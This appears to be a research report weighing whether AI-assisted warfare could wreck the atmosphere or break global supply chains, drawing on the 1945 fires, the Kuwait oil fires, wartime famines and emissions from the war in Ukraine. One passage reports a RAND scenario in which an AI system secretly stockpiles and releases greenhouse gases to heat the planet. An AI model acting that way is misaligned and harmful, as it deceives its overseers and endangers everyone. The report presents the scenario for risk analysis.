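# Could AI-driven war cause global environmental damage or supply-chain collapse? What the evidence supports

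## The claim and how it can be tested

AI-driven war is war in which AI systems find, rank or attack targets, or plan operations, faster or in greater numbers than human staff could alone. It mainly involves two kinds of system. A decision-support system is military software that fuses intelligence and proposes targets or plans for a human to approve. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, reports that several countries already use such software in war. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armies have these too, though how they have used them is often disputed. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) cites a 2021 UN report suggesting that a Turkish-made drone had attacked fleeing soldiers in Libya with no human in control.

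Some writers on catastrophic risk fear that AI-driven war could ruin the atmosphere or the wider environment, or break the supply chains that bring people food, fuel and medicine. They often make only part of this claim, and the parts are not always consistent with each other. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes one of the most detailed versions. In its scenario, automation makes states self-sufficient, so they trade less and have less to lose by fighting. They use fleets of tens of millions of drones to guard their borders, with software that retaliates when an opponent crosses set "red lines". One side crosses a line, the other side's drones strike back at once, the counterattack crosses a more serious line, and the exchange grows into a world war that kills almost everyone.

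That story includes no environmental collapse, and broken supply chains don't cause its deaths because its states have already stopped relying on trade. Environmental ruin occurs in a different scenario by Critch and Tsimerman, in which machine industry covers farmland with solar panels and people starve without any war. They present both scenarios as possibilities to avoid, not as forecasts. Anyone testing the combined claim must first specify what would collapse, and then what role AI would play.

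### What would have to collapse

Weather happens in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, which reaches up to roughly 10 kilometres. The stratosphere lies above it, up to about 50 kilometres, and its air mixes very little vertically because it gets warmer with height. Soot, or black carbon, is made up of dark particles from fires. These particles absorb sunlight, which warms the surrounding air and shades the ground. Rain and settling clear soot out of the troposphere within days or weeks. In the stratosphere it can stay for years, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered.

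The height that smoke reaches therefore matters as much as the amount. Smoke can keep rising after it leaves the fire because sunlight heats the sooty air, a process called self-lofting. *Ground/space, passive/active remote sensing observations coupled with particle dispersion modelling* (2019) explains that self-lofting acts only on smoke that is already high in the troposphere or above it, and that the boundary between the troposphere and the stratosphere stops most smoke from rising further. Scientists measure the soot in teragrams (Tg), each equal to a million tonnes.

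"Atmospheric collapse" has no settled scientific meaning, but it could refer to three different things. The first is a loss of sunlight, when soot in the stratosphere shades and cools the ground for years. The familiar example is nuclear winter, in which the soot comes from cities set on fire by nuclear weapons. The second is the loss of the ozone layer, the part of the stratosphere that absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet light. According to the National Academies, smoke and the nitrogen oxides from nuclear explosions would deplete it.

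The remaining meaning is a change in the air's composition. Every modern war changes it slightly by burning fuel, and researchers measure the result in CO2-equivalent, the amount of carbon dioxide that would warm the climate as much as a given mix of greenhouse gases. The Sociable reports a scenario from RAND, a US research institute, in which the change is large enough to threaten civilisation because an AI system secretly stockpiles greenhouse gases and releases them all to heat the planet. This would be sabotage of the climate and would not require a war.

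Keeping these effects separate prevents the common mistake of confusing one with another. For example, a burning oil depot adds carbon dioxide to the air and may poison people downwind, but it barely dims the sun unless its smoke reaches the stratosphere.

A supply-chain disruption is a fall in the flow of goods that raises prices and causes local shortages while most people can still obtain essentials. A collapse is a fall so deep and long that large populations in many countries cannot obtain food, fuel, water or medicine. Disruption can still kill people, especially in poor countries that import their grain or fertiliser. The loss of a supplier leads to collapse only if stocks, other routes, substitutes and rationing all fail too. The places to watch are chokepoints, which are single places, such as a strait or a factory cluster, through which a large share of the world supply of some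 good passes.

### Four ways AI could add to the harm

AI could make war, or escalation within a war, more likely. It could also lead armies to strike more targets or different ones, and make attacks cheap enough for more actors to carry out.

Each of these needs a counterfactual, an estimate of the damage the same war would have done without AI. Otherwise, every refinery fire in a war where one side used targeting software would count as damage caused by the software. RAND researchers who studied extinction risk make the underlying point in Scientific American: "we humans don't need AI's help to destroy ourselves."

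The *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked 75 researchers in AI safety and governance to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among several causes. "War" meant a war between humans that would not have ended in catastrophe without developments in AI. The median answer for each of the five named causes, including war, was between 10% and 12.5%. These figures are shares of an assumed catastrophe and don't measure how likely one is. Respondents rated their confidence in their answers at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. A reader pointed out that this definition of war seemed to cover a nuclear war that a well-behaved AI would have prevented, had anyone built one in time. The survey team replied that they had meant to include such cases but could not be sure that respondents had read it that way.

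There are several arguments that AI makes war more likely. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that a state that sends machines in place of soldiers risks fewer of its soldiers' lives by attacking, and therefore less political damage. Garcia is more concerned that software that speeds up operations leaves commanders less time to notice a mistake. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares the danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and warns of a "flash war" that begins with a small machine error. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the race to build advanced AI as a further strain on relations that could help turn a crisis over Taiwan into war.

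If any of this is right, the stakes are large, because AI would have caused all the damage of a war that would not otherwise have happened. This claim is also the hardest of the four to check, because nobody can rerun a crisis without the software. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a literature review, repeats the worry that AI-based warfare might lead to large-scale war, and lists the lack of probabilistic risk estimates among the gaps in research on existential risk.

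The number of strikes is easier to reason about. Decision-support software can sift intelligence faster than officers can, so a headquarters may approve more targets in a day. This will lead to more strikes if the air force had more bombs than targets, but if it was already short of bombs or aircraft, it will do much the same amount of damage, perhaps sooner. Testing the software's effect therefore means comparing what was struck with what human staffs would have struck using the same aircraft and munitions. The 2026 air campaign against Iran is a real case where this comparison can be tried.

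AI could increase or reduce the harm by changing which targets are hit. Garcia notes that supporters expect it to improve accuracy and reduce casualties. A more accurate strike on a weapons store next to a chemical works is less likely to release chemicals over people downwind. But a commander who wants to do the most harm could use the same software to find the few transformers or pumping stations whose loss would cause it. Ten strikes on fuel tanks may do more environmental damage than a thousand on trucks, so the number of targets alone is a poor measure of that damage.

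Low cost matters mainly for attackers who could otherwise have done little. Non-state groups already use drones against infrastructure. Maas and colleagues mention attacks on oil pipelines and airports in the Yemen conflict. The relevant comparison is with the damage such attackers could have done using ordinary drones, mines or rockets, which is often considerable.

### Whether autonomous weapons could do it alone

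A chapter by Maas and colleagues gives the most careful treatment of autonomous weapons as a global danger in their own right. Their threshold is one million deaths, within minutes to several years, across at least several regions of the world. A world war would reach that threshold far more easily than a single type of weapon would. They conclude that swarms of autonomous weapons are unlikely to reach it in the near term, and that combining AI with nuclear weapons is considerably more dangerous. Their argument depends on premises about cost, numbers and reach.

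Maas and colleagues' cost argument responds to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against such weapons. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, the institute assumes that a microdrone with a small explosive charge costs $100. If half the drones miss, each death takes two. Doubling the cost to cover delivery gives $400 per death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths. Maas and colleagues compare this with the price of nuclear weapons, which is about $4.9 million for a US B61 bomb (without the bomber) and $48.5 million for a Minuteman III missile with three warheads. They argue that a state that already has nuclear weapons gains little by building swarms, though they admit that the cost difference is not dramatic. They also concede that swarms might appeal to states that cannot get fissile material. The institute emphasizes this point, since developing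 a nuclear weapon costs billions before the first warhead exists.

The premise about numbers is the most outdated. Maas and colleagues rely on a 2019 forecast by Janes, a defence-information firm, that the world would buy more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. The forecast predates the full-scale war in Ukraine, where both armies have used small explosive drones in very large numbers, and it is no longer a guide to what industry can make. Even the older figures were not that reassuring. At the institute's rate of two drones per death, a million deaths would take two million drones, and the chapter gives consumer drone sales in 2020 as around five million. Maas and colleagues acknowledge that if commercial factories all switched to making weapons, an attack on the scale of a global catastrophe "could come into range", and that a state preparing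 to fight an equally powerful one might well increase production.

The stronger assumption is that the drones can reach their victims. Very small drones lack the power, range and payload to do much beyond reconnaissance, and larger ones cost more and are harder to hide. An attacker with two million drones would have to transport them to within flying distance of their victims in several regions and get them past any defences. The institute replies that enough drones to kill 100,000 people could plausibly fit in one 40-foot shipping container. That would help with a surprise attack on one city, but less with a campaign across continents. Alexey Turchin, whose work Maas and colleagues discuss, thinks swarms could become a catastrophic risk only if several conditions were met at once, including extremely cheap manufacture and defences that fail to keep up. He suggests each drone would have to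 cost less than $1, a hundredth of the institute's figure.

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that autonomous cyber-weapons are a credible and neglected route to catastrophe. The case against drone swarms causing catastrophe relies heavily on limits on factory output, which do not apply to software that can copy itself. Whether such software could do lasting physical damage worldwide is a separate and harder question.

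The dispute over swarms is about how many people the weapons could kill, so it has limited bearing on environmental damage. The institute itself observes that swarms would leave the territory "relatively undamaged and quickly inhabitable", and a weapon that kills with a few grams of explosive puts no soot in the stratosphere. Maas and colleagues have a more relevant paragraph on nuclear power plants and "pinch points" such as narrow canals, breadbasket regions and internet connections. Drones could attack any of these, with regional or even global effects. They doubt that the attacks need autonomous weapons, and find it unclear that the deaths would pass a million. Both doubts seem fair, but a single paragraph is too brief to test the claim well.

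A weapon can also contribute to damage indirectly. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* treats military AI chiefly as something that could raise the risk of other disasters, such as great-power war and nuclear instability. The case against swarms does not rule out this indirect risk.

### Three grades of evidence

Evidence on these questions comes in three grades. Something is observed if people measured it in a real event. *The 2019/20 Australian wildfires generated a persistent smoke-charged vortex* (Khaykin, Legras and colleagues, 2020) used satellite data to estimate that the fires lifted about 0.4 ± 0.2 Tg of particles into the stratosphere. It also tracked one patch of smoke for three months as the sun heated it and it rose to about 35 kilometres, which shows that self-lofting happens, at least for forest smoke.

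A result is modelled if someone calculated it from stated inputs. Firstpost's *What happens if nuclear war strikes* describes a study in which researchers simulated ten years of maize growth after six possible nuclear wars, ranging from a war between India and Pakistan that produces 5 Tg of soot to one between the United States and Russia that produces 150–165 Tg. No one has measured a harvest under those conditions. The results depend on the accuracy of the soot estimates, and the National Academies warn that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the explosions to the effects on society. Many papers combine different grades of evidence. For example, Khaykin and colleagues observed the smoke but used a model to calculate how much sunlight it blocked from reaching the ground.

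An idea is conjectured if its author argues for it without measurement or calculation. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, describes a computer virus that spreads through linked AI services and cuts tens of millions of people off from their money and essential services. Martin scores such scenarios from 1 to 10 for likelihood and severity, but says the scores rest on "initial intuition and judgement", so they do not make the scenarios models. Conjecture is useful for deciding what to study, but it cannot show that the harm is likely.

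The cases relevant to the claim span this scale. Researchers have measured the damage from past wars and the war in Ukraine, and the older wars show what armies can do to the air, land and trade without AI, which is the baseline for any counterfactual. The campaign against Iran is a real war with AI targeting, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz is a real disruption at a chokepoint. For a war over Taiwan, a worldwide loss of power or a nuclear winter, there are only models and scenario studies. Simulated crises played out by language models are hard to place on the scale, because researchers can observe what the models choose but nobody has seen them make those choices in a war. The idea that machines could remake the atmosphere is the furthest from anything anyone has tried.

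## What past wars did to the air, the land and world trade

Armies without AI have burned cities, stripped forests, set oilfields on fire and cut countries off from food imports. The city fires of 1945 and the oilfield fires of 1991 are the closest thing to an experiment on how smoke from war behaves in the atmosphere.

### The burned cities of 1945

Between 3 February and 9 August 1945, US B-29 bombers burned 461 square kilometres in 69 Japanese cities. Incendiary bombs caused nearly all of the burning, and the atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki produced less than 5% of the smoke. Robock and Zambri (2018) investigated whether the smoke cooled the planet in *Did Smoke From City Fires in World War II Cause Global Cooling?*

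Nobody measured the smoke, so researchers estimated it by multiplying five numbers. The first two were the area burned and the fuel on each square metre, for which they used a Hiroshima figure of 160 kilograms. (The paper prints 1.6, but this must be a slip, since it would give a hundredth of their result.) They assumed that 1.6% of the fuel became soot and that rain left 80% of the soot in the air. They guessed that about half of the remaining soot reached the stratosphere. That share is low because the bombers came at night and the sun could not heat the smoke until morning, when some of the fires had already gone out. Their result was about 0.5 Tg of soot, which they call "extremely uncertain". On the same assumptions, the bombing of German cities added about 0.15 Tg over 1944 and 1945.

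The height the smoke reached is as poorly known as its mass. The National Academies describe wartime observations as sparse and give an estimate of 9 to 12 kilometres for the Hamburg firestorm of July 1943. That is close to the bottom of the stratosphere, but Robock and Zambri know of no observation of smoke from any Second World War fire entering the stratosphere directly.

In earlier climate models, 5 Tg of soot cooled the world by about 1°C after a year, and for small amounts the cooling was roughly proportional to the soot. The 1945 fires should therefore have cooled the world by 0.1 to 0.2°C. At first sight, the temperature record fits this estimate, since average temperatures over land fell in 1945 by about 0.1°C worldwide and 0.2°C in the Northern Hemisphere.

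The seasonal timing doesn't fit, because the cold came at the beginning of 1945, before the fires could have put smoke into the stratosphere. The expected cooling is also no bigger than ordinary variation, since the annual global average in climate models typically varies by about 0.12°C without soot. Sea temperature records can't settle the question either, because measurement methods changed after the war. Sailors measured the temperature of water hauled up in buckets, and in wartime they took the buckets indoors to avoid showing a light on deck, which warmed the water. After the war they went back to working outside, and many ships changed their method altogether. As a result, the records show a false drop of 0.3°C between 1945 and 1946.

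Sunlight readings are slightly more suggestive. Two mountain observatories, one in Chile and one in California, recorded slightly weaker sunlight in 1944 and 1945. Industrial haze is a poor explanation, because 1945 was the dimmer year and factories in Germany, Japan and eventually the United States were producing less by then. But the dimming was about half of what 0.5 Tg of soot should have caused. Robock and Zambri conclude that, if the readings are right, their estimate of the smoke was probably too high.

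They add, correctly, that none of this is evidence against nuclear winter, though it isn't evidence for it either. The episode does give a rough sense of scale. An air force burned much of urban Japan in six months, and any effect on the climate was too small to distinguish from normal variation. The smallest nuclear war in the maize study mentioned earlier produces 5 Tg of soot, ten times the estimate for 1945.

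### Herbicide in Vietnam

In Vietnam the US damaged the environment deliberately, whereas any effect of the fires in Japan on the climate was accidental. Between 1961 and 1971 US aircraft sprayed herbicides, including Agent Orange, on about 1.5 million hectares, close to a tenth of South Vietnam, to strip the cover from enemy troops and destroy their crops. They sprayed some areas several times. Inland forest often survived one spraying, but mangroves usually did not, and more than a third of the country's mangroves died. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1974 that the mangroves would need about a century to grow back unaided. Replanting restored a large stand near Ho Chi Minh City in about two decades, but some upland forest was still grass and bamboo a generation later. Dioxin, a poison that contaminated Agent Orange, persisted in the soil around former air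 bases after the war. The damage was severe and long-lasting, but it was limited to the region.

### The Kuwait oil fires and the forecasts

People arguing about war and the atmosphere most often cite Kuwait in 1991. Iraq had invaded in August 1990 and threatened to set fire to all 363 of Kuwait's producing oil wells if a US-led coalition tried to drive its army out.

The first wells burned on 22 January, the day Carl Sagan, an astronomer who had helped develop the theory of nuclear winter, appeared on ABC's *Nightline*. According to Discover (1992), he compared the likely effects of the fires to those of the 1815 eruption of Tambora, an Indonesian volcano, which led to a "year without a summer" and crop failures in North America and western Europe. Sagan said something similar "seems to be in the cards" for South Asia, and perhaps for a significant part of the Northern Hemisphere too.

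He gave the reasoning a week later in *Soot clouds over Islam* (Sagan and Turco, 1991), an essay with the atmospheric scientist Richard Turco that the Los Angeles Times printed as *A Weapon Beyond Control*. Their argument relied on self-lofting. The higher the soot rose, the farther east the wind would carry it before rain brought it down. Since the wells could burn for months, fresh smoke would replace whatever the rain removed. Sagan and Turco warned that the smoke might cover all of South Asia, or even 20% to 40% of the Northern Hemisphere, and that a single night of frost under it could destroy the Asian rice crop. They also worried about the monsoon, which begins when the Tibetan plateau heats up in summer and draws in moist air from the ocean. Smoke that cooled the plateau by a couple of degrees might stop the rain.

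The same essay ruled out damage to the ozone layer, because the smoke would not rise high enough, and said there would be too little carbon dioxide to have a measurable greenhouse effect. It also said the cooling was not certain. Turco later complained to Discover that "all the contingencies get dropped out" on television.

Roylance (1991), in *Scientists fear crop damage from Oil fire*, quoted John Birks, a chemist who co-wrote the first paper on the smoke of nuclear war. Birks expected significant effects on climate only if Iraq ignited 300 to 500 pressurised wells, nearly half of Kuwait's total, which it later did. Those wells would burn 2 million barrels of oil a day and put a million tonnes of soot into the air in a month. If they burned for several months, he expected environmental consequences in Iran, Afghanistan, Pakistan and India, with freezing temperatures where the clouds lingered.

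Other scientists disagreed at the time. In a January report for the Pentagon, the consulting firm Pacific-Sierra Research dismissed the idea that the smoke would change the climate but warned of "massive and unprecedented pollution". In February, when about 200 wells were burning, the atmospheric chemist F. Sherwood Rowland told reporters that most scientists expected no worldwide effects, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Kuwait Oil Well Fires Threaten Health, Crops*. Michael MacCracken, who led a modelling team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, thought the worst plausible fires would make a cloud about as bad as a smoggy day at Los Angeles airport, according to *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted*.

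Two modelling studies published that spring came closest. Browning, Allam, Ballard and colleagues (1991), in *Environmental effects from burning oil wells in Kuwait*, calculated that most of the smoke would stay in the lowest few kilometres of the atmosphere. They predicted that days would be about 10°C cooler within 200 kilometres of the fires and that the monsoon would change no more than it does in an ordinary year. Unlike the January forecasters, they could check their model against satellite images of the real smoke. Bakan and colleagues (1991), in *Climate response to smoke from the burning oil wells in Kuwait*, found 4°C of cooling around the Gulf and no statistically significant effect beyond it.

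### What the aircraft found

As the Iraqi army fled in late February, it damaged 749 wells, storage tanks and refineries, 610 of which caught fire. Two research aircraft flew through the smoke from 16 May to 12 June. *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* (Hobbs and Radke, 1992) used the carbon in the plume to estimate that about 4.6 million barrels of oil were burning each day, slightly less than the United States was importing. The fires produced about 2% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions and more than half as much sulphur dioxide as all US power stations.

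The fires burned more than twice as much oil as Birks's prediction required. But they released only about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day, or 0.1 Tg a month, a tenth of what he had expected. Each barrel produced roughly a twentieth of the predicted soot because the oil burned more cleanly than he had assumed.

The smoke was also less black. Wells bring up salty water along with the oil, and some of the plumes were white because more than 80% of their mass was salt. In the combined plume downwind, salt made up about 30% of the particles and soot only 15% to 20%. Paler smoke absorbs less sunlight, so it rises less. The sun still warmed the plume at a rate of about 25°C a day near noon, and the aircraft crews saw some of the smoke rise as it warmed. But even after the smoke had travelled 1,600 kilometres, they never found any above about 6 kilometres, well below the stratosphere, which begins at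 about 13 kilometres over the Gulf.

The weather also kept the smoke low. Over the Gulf that spring, the air in some layers grew warmer with height, or barely cooled. Rising smoke loses its buoyancy when it reaches such a layer and spreads sideways. A very hot fire can push smoke through the layer, but the well fires were too weak.

The smoke from Kuwait was trapped in the lower air, where rain could reach it. Its particles attracted water, which Hobbs and Radke attribute to the kind of fuel and to the unusual speed at which sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides disappeared from the plume. Cloud droplets formed readily on the particles and rain carried them down, so the average particle probably stayed up for only days. Forecasters had thought of soot as oily and water-repellent, and the nuclear winter models assumed that 75% to 90% of it would stay aloft.

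In *Space View of the 1991 Gulf War Kuwaiti Oil Fires*, Torres, Bhartia and Larko (2014) found from satellite records that the smoke plume had at times crossed the Sahara as far as the North Atlantic. Other researchers thought they had detected the smoke in Hawaii and Wyoming. Hobbs and Radke accepted that this was possible but considered the amounts far too small to affect the climate.

Under the thick part of the plume, the smoke absorbed 75% to 80% of the sunlight and let only about a tenth through. Temperatures in Kuwait were sometimes 20°F (about 11°C) below normal, according to Discover. In Bahrain, some 400 kilometres away, the average for May was about 4°C below normal, making it the coldest May in 35 years. The monsoon still came despite the smoke. Thomas Sullivan, a meteorologist at Livermore, later ran a simulation in which smoke drifted over parts of India that had had heavy rain,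 and over Bangladesh around the time of a cyclone that killed about 140,000 people. He wondered whether the particles had made the rain heavier, but this is conjecture because his evidence was an overlap between real weather and simulated smoke. The smoke could not have caused the cyclone.

Kuwaitis faced more immediate harm. Public health experts who met at Harvard that August estimated that the polluted air would kill 1,000 of them within a year. Acid fell on the country, and soot and oil droplets coated the desert in a tar-like layer. Wells that had not caught fire spilled oil, which formed lakes and sank into the sand. A separate spill put about 250 million gallons into the Gulf, twice the previous world record. Crews got better at putting out the fires with practice and extinguished the last one on 6 November, though experts had said the fires might burn for years.

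### What Kuwait proves

Critics of nuclear winter cite the Kuwait oil fires as a test that the theory failed. The physicist Fred Singer, who debated Sagan on *Nightline*, said in an interview published by the Independent Institute, a US think tank, that the fires produced a great deal of smoke, which rained out after a few days. He considered the whole hypothesis politics disguised as science.

In *Consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts*, Toon and colleagues (2007) give the defenders' answer, which is that the Kuwait oil fires released far less heat per square metre than a burning city. A burning oil well releases around 300 megawatts, and the wells in Kuwait stood roughly a kilometre apart, which comes to about 300 watts per square metre. The fire at Hiroshima released about 2 million megawatts from 13 square kilometres, or about 170,000 watts per square metre. Hundreds of small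 fires make separate plumes, each of which mixes with the cooler air around it and soon stops rising. In a firestorm the flames merge and feed a single column, which is how smoke from Hamburg rose as high as it did.

The difference in heat is large enough to refute the simplest version of the criticism. Smoke from scattered wells stayed low because the fires were weak and the air was stable, so they give little evidence of how high smoke from a burning city would rise. Turco also told Discover that comparisons with nuclear winter were irrelevant because the fires would produce less than 1% as much smoke as a full-scale nuclear war.

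But the defenders of nuclear winter can't dismiss Kuwait altogether. Turco made his forecast with a scaled-down version of his nuclear winter methods, and several of his inputs were wrong. Hobbs and Radke examined the inputs that also apply to nuclear winter. The nuclear winter calculations of the time assumed that 3% to 10% of burning petroleum turns into soot, with an average of 6%. In the plumes from the Kuwaiti wells, the figure was 0.3% to 0.6%. For pools of oil burning on the ground, which are more like the oil fires a nuclear war would start, it was 1.6% in one case and 2.8% in another.

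This correction has a limited effect because petroleum accounted for only about 34% of the soot in those calculations. If all of it burned like the two pools, total soot would fall by about a fifth, or by a little under a third if it burned as cleanly as the wells. Either change is smaller than the uncertainty about how much fuel a city contains. It is still a little surprising that Toon and colleagues were using the 6% average for petroleum sixteen years after the fires.

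However, smoke from the pool fires was darker than the smoke in the nuclear winter models, so it would absorb more sunlight and rise more readily. The cold under the plume also confirmed the first step of the theory, that thick smoke chills the ground beneath it. Hobbs and Radke, following Sagan, described parts of the Gulf as a small-scale imitation of nuclear winter.

How much soot rain would remove is harder to judge. The Kuwaiti smoke particles attracted water partly because of salt and sulphur that came up with the oil, and smoke from burning houses would have a different make-up. Toon and colleagues kept the assumption that rain removes only a fifth of the soot as the soot rises. They based this on studies of forest fires, where a cloud's water is spread over so many particles that the droplets stay too small to fall. Nobody has measured the fraction removed in a large city fire.

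If the 1991 Kuwait oil fires had emitted soot at the rate measured in May and June for all eight months, the total would have been about 0.9 Tg, more than Robock and Zambri think Japan's burning cities sent into the stratosphere in 1945. Almost none of the Kuwait soot rose high enough to affect the global climate. The fires in Japan may have been hot enough to lift soot that high, but they produced too little to cause detectable cooling. To dim the sun for years, a war would have to combine the heat of a firestorm with many times the soot of 1945, and no war has done so. Estimates of whether a nuclear attack on modern cities would do so depend on models of city fires. Kuwait is a direct precedent for burning oil installations, including those hit in Iran in 2026, and it suggests that the danger is mainly to people downwind rather than to the global climate.

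### Trade and food in the world wars

In both world wars, people far from the fighting suffered greatly from the loss of trade but little from smoke. Trade totals for the war years are unreliable, partly because governments kept their figures secret, so some of the best estimates come from comparing pairs of countries over long periods. Using this method for 1870 to 1997, the economists Reuven Glick and Alan Taylor estimated that war cut trade between enemies by roughly four-fifths, and trade between a country at war and a neutral one by about a tenth. The effects lasted for up to a decade after the war ended.

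However, the size of a fall in trade is a poor guide to hunger. The economic historians Giovanni Federico and Antonio Tena-Junguito, who reconstructed world trade from 1800 to 1938, found that it recovered from the First World War during the 1920s and then shrank by about a third in the Great Depression. That slump ruined farmers because food was cheap and many people could not afford to buy what they grew. In wartime, by contrast, ships could not bring people the food they needed.

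Before 1914, Germany imported perhaps a quarter of its food, along with fodder and fertiliser. The British blockade cut off most of these imports, while the German army took men and horses from the farms and used nitrogen for explosives instead of fertiliser. Several hundred thousand civilians died of hunger and related diseases. Historians still disagree about how many of those deaths to blame on the blockade and how many on the German government's clumsy rationing.

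Britain never starved, though it depended on imports far more than Germany did. Its food imports fell by about half during the Second World War, but it kept the Atlantic route open, ploughed up pasture to grow wheat and potatoes, and rationed food. It could do this because it had a strong navy, money and credit, and a government that made feeding its own people a high priority.

During the Second World War, a blockade and German requisitioning caused a famine in occupied Greece that killed around 300,000 people. In Bengal, then under British rule, two to three million died in 1943 after Japan's conquest of Burma ended imports of Burmese rice. Those imports were a small part of Bengal's supply, and the economist Amartya Sen argued that wartime inflation was a bigger cause of the famine because it raised food prices beyond what labourers could afford. The historian Lizzie Collingham estimates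 that hunger and related disease killed 20 million or more people during the war, about the same as the number of soldiers killed. Nothing since, including the oil shocks of the 1970s, has come as close to a supply-chain collapse. Many of the dead were in places under siege, occupation or colonial rule, where the people in control often sent the remaining food elsewhere.

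## The war in Ukraine: damage measured year by year

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began on 24 February 2022, and researchers have tracked the environmental damage from almost the first month, which nobody did during the world wars. Both armies also use far more drones than in any earlier war, and a growing share of those drones steer themselves for part of the flight. The war therefore provides good measurements of the damage and some evidence of how much of it AI caused.

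### How researchers count the emissions

The most complete figures come from the Initiative on GHG Accounting of War, a group of carbon-footprint specialists founded in March 2022. *Climate Damage Caused by Russia's War in Ukraine* (de Klerk, Shlapak and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three years and explains the method in detail. The newest edition, under the same title (de Klerk, Shlapak and colleagues, 2026), puts the total after four years at 311.4 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, including about 75 million from the fourth year. A Ukrainian deputy minister still used that total at the UN climate conference in November 2026, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı (2026).

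| Source of emissions (million tonnes of CO2-equivalent) | After three years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| Warfare: fuel, ammunition, lost equipment, fortifications | 81.7 | 114.1 |
| Rebuilding | 64.2 | 73.3 |
| Fires in landscapes and buildings | 49.4 | 70.3 |
| Rerouted flights | 20.3 | 29.8 |
| Damaged energy sites | 17.0 | 18.6 |
| Refugees' travel | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| Total | 236.8 | 311.4 |

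The initiative tries to count only emissions that would not have happened without the invasion. Fuel is the largest item and one of the least certain, because armies don't publish how much they burn. De Klerk and colleagues estimated that Russia used at least 7.7 million extra tonnes of fuel over three years, based on the extra fuel that trains carried to the regions bordering Ukraine, and at most 22.2 million, based on the number of Russian soldiers in Ukraine. They used the average, 14.9 million. They put emissions from both armies' fuel at 73 million tonnes, but the lower and upper limits give a range of about 40 to 106 million.

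The estimate for flights is based on the routes airlines flew in a typical week before the invasion and a typical week after it. Russia has closed Siberian airspace to many Western airlines, so a flight from London to Tokyo takes nearly three hours longer. The estimate for energy sites is based on the number of fuel tanks destroyed and how full they were thought to have been. Most of the emissions in that category came from a single act of sabotage in September 2022, when explosions broke the Nord Stream gas pipelines under the Baltic and released about 465,000 tonnes of methane.

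About two-fifths of the initiative's three-year total is emissions that it counts as still to come. These include all emissions from rebuilding, which covers the concrete, steel and other materials that Ukraine will need to replace what the war has destroyed. The rest is carbon that dead trees will release as they rot.

Lower gas use in Europe offset little of the war's emissions. Burning less gas in 2022 cut Europe's emissions by 61 million tonnes, but a switch to oil, changes in power generation and the extra energy needed to ship liquefied gas cancelled nearly all of that reduction.

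Ukraine plans to claim more than $57 billion from Russia for the climate damage, so it has an interest in a high figure. The initiative says it works with the Ukrainian government but takes no instructions from it. Errors in the estimate would have to be enormous to matter to the question of global damage. The European Commission's *GHG emissions of all world countries* (2026) puts the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at 54.1 billion tonnes, excluding land-use change. The war's emissions in its fourth year were equal to about 0.14% of that, and its emissions over all four years to about 0.6%, or roughly two days of world emissions. World emissions grew by 380 million tonnes between 2024 and 2025, more than the war's total since it began.

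A common rule of thumb in climate science is that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45°C. By that rule, the war's emissions will add roughly a ten-thousandth of a degree.

### Burned forests

Fires do more lasting damage within Ukraine than these global figures suggest. To separate the war's fires from ordinary ones, analysts traced burned areas by hand on satellite images and drew a zone extending 30 kilometres on each side of the front line, including everywhere the front had been. They compared fires in this zone with fires elsewhere in the same type of vegetation, in the same season and in similar fire weather. They attributed 88% of the burned area inside the zone to the war. This is better evidence than a comparison with earlier years, when the weather was different.

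Over the first three years, fires burned about 2.04 million hectares of Ukraine, 77% of it in the zone around the front, which covers only a third of the country. Most of the burned land was cropland and grass. About 230,000 hectares were forest, half of which burned in the third year, when the summer was unusually dry and firefighters could not work near the fighting. De Klerk and colleagues report that landscape fires of all kinds burned another 1.39 million hectares in 2025.

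Euronews (2025) reported a much larger figure, about three million hectares of Ukrainian forest destroyed or damaged by the war. That is thirteen times the forest area that burned in the first three years, so it can't refer to fire alone. Forest that is mined or damaged by shelling may still be standing.

These fires will cause emissions for years. Zibtsev, Vasylyshyn and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial quantification of the impact of the Russo–Ukrainian War on landscape fires*, estimated that the fires released 14.2 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent immediately and that the loss of forest will release another 32.4 million.

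### The Kakhovka dam

The worst single environmental loss of the war came on 6 June 2023, when the Kakhovka dam on the Dnipro river broke. Russian forces held the dam at the time. Ukraine says they blew it up, which Russia denies. Engineers who studied the evidence for news organisations found that an explosion inside the structure was the most likely cause.

*Water at war*, Neumann's account of research led by a German freshwater institute, reports that 16.4 of the reservoir's 18 cubic kilometres of water drained towards the Black Sea over two weeks. The flood affected 110,000 people and 60,000 buildings. The governor of Kherson region said that about 600 square kilometres were under water near the peak, mostly on the Russian-held bank. Officials on the two sides together counted fewer than a hundred dead, but an Associated Press investigation later found that hundreds had died in the occupied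 town of Oleshky alone.

According to the studies cited in *Hemeroby reveals the dynamics of vegetation cover*, the water carried oil products, pesticides, heavy metals and sewage down the river, and millions of fish and molluscs died as the reservoir emptied. A plume of polluted fresh water spread over the Black Sea shelf and harmed animals on the sea floor.

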